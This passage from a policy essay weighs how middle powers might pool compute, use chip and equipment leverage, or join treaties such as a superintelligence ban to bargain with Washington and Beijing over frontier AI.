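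The club would begin with about €20 billion of planned European facilities, each holding up to 100,000 advanced chips. Anton Leicht's allied frontier model would need about 3 million chips. He estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea together produce roughly $35 trillion a year, so they could pay the $500 billion with about 0.35 percent of their annual income over the four years. But Leicht expects that Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer their own deals with Washington. If only Canada and countries making up half of the EU's economy took part, the share would be about 1 percent.

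The project's members may find it easier to raise money than to get American consent. They would have to buy chips from the American company Nvidia and would probably begin with American coding systems. Washington could withhold both or impose tariffs on unrelated goods. Leicht thinks members could threaten to hold back lithography machines and memory, but he doubts that governments will attempt the project. In *The Awareness Gap*, he worries that middle powers misplay their position because they do not realise how fast AI is advancing. A government that expects slow progress may give up its leverage for too little or wait too long to use it.

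Tom Davidson's plan, published by Forethought, avoids the cost of building a frontier model. Middle powers would support the United States against China and demand the same commercial access as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They would also host data centres and buy large stakes in AI companies. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that the plan is far outside what governments would consider today.

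A threat to turn to China would be more believable from some members than from others. Taiwan could hardly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory, and Japan would also find it difficult. A European government could turn to China more easily, but it would have to defy American export controls. China would also have to supply models on better terms, and might demand political support in return. Even so, a plausible Chinese offer would reduce the harm to members if the coalition failed, so they would need less confidence in one another.

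Davidson also wants middle powers to secure protection that would outlast their leverage, such as an AI that refuses to subjugate them or the power to disable American data centres. He warns that their leverage will shrink the longer they wait. But he may overestimate how long they could cooperate, since the members that control the scarcest supplies would get the best separate offers.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal. It argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful technological agency by working together, although none can match the United States or China alone. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also prefers small partnerships built on complementary strengths to pursuing complete independence. Britain and Canada, for instance, could share computing power and test each other's fallback systems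 without asking anyone to cut off the leader. Such a partnership would be easier to sustain than an embargo, but it would give its members less influence over a settlement.

A follow-up to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* proposes a treaty through which middle powers would stop any country, including the leaders, from developing superintelligence. Members would first restrict trade in AI hardware and services, then impose sanctions on a violator, and finally cut all economic ties with it. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect only once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population, so that the first governments to sign would not have to confront Washington or Beijing alone.

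The countries in Leicht's coalition produce about 30 percent of world output but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. They would therefore need India or several large developing countries, and India has already moved closer to Washington. The leaders could also wait until the treaty took effect and then offer one member a better deal. The proposal acknowledges that even complete isolation might not stop the leaders if they believed superintelligence was near. If the coalition attacked in self-defence, it would risk war with a nuclear-armed state.

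The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a ban could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud access. Middle powers control many of the factories, but American companies design most of the chips and run most of the cloud services. A treaty among middle powers would be far more likely to work if the United States joined, but they could then no longer use it to bargain against an American leader.

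### Why a coalition may be too weak

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical of the effort. He argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Dependence gives them a reason to bargain together but also makes a failed attempt worse for them. If retaliation lowered the payoff for holding out in a failed coalition from 1 to −1, each country in the invented example would need to believe the coalition had a 67 percent chance of success, rather than 50 percent, to hold out.

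Some governments may also do well by signing early. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as aligning with the United States from a position of strength. The UAE was the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. A country with money, energy and few rivals for the same role may get more from a separate deal than from a coalition that also has to satisfy poorer members.

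The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) advises middle powers to concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their economies, because they were never going to win the race to build it. They would still need lasting access to foreign models, so adaptation would not fully replace bargaining. But a country that used those models well would be a more valuable customer, and its hospitals and factories would gain even if no coalition formed.

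The sceptics seem right to doubt that weaker states could form a broad alliance able to dictate terms to the leader. A few suppliers with a shared interest might still win a narrower promise, such as six months' notice before Washington withdrew a model. The leader would give up little by agreeing, and the suppliers could show that they were serious by delaying some deliveries without stopping them all.

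### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers could also settle matters between themselves. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that smaller countries feared the three men would divide the world into spheres of influence and decide Ukraine's future without Kyiv or the rest of Europe.

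According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and their declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said officials from the three countries would keep coordinating. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute saw the declaration's defence of state officials' immunity from international courts as a warning that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

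Washington and Beijing still compete for the same partners, so neither would readily abandon them. Tiido's *Rising powers in the wake of America's decline*, a summary of Robin Niblett's 2026 book *After America*, says all three powers have recently shown their limits, as the United States did in the war with Iran. But Washington and Beijing would not need to divide the world to reach a narrow agreement on AI. They might agree only to keep dangerous models away from everyone else, and middle powers could then no longer threaten to turn to China.

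One detailed safety proposal would openly give the two powers this kind of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt run by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. These two would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure to join, and could use sanctions if that failed. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also ban keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

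A French laboratory or an Indian university would have to obey these rules without having helped to write them. They might still be better off, because the halt would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead and reduce the danger from an AI that nobody could control. The terms would matter more to them than whether Washington and Beijing had talked first.

In the 1960s, weaker states changed a treaty that the two superpowers had drafted. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. The other governments won a clearer right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. Italy and West Germany also resisted a permanent commitment, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years. Its members agreed in 1995, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. These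 states had leverage because the treaty would have been of little use without their signatures.

A halt on AI would need fewer signatures, because only a handful of countries make the necessary chips. Scher and colleagues would let the council admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", though they want to keep it small. The Netherlands and South Korea could reasonably expect to be considered. The two great powers could offer each of them a seat, and the Dutch or the South Koreans might prefer that to holding out for terms that also protected Kenya.
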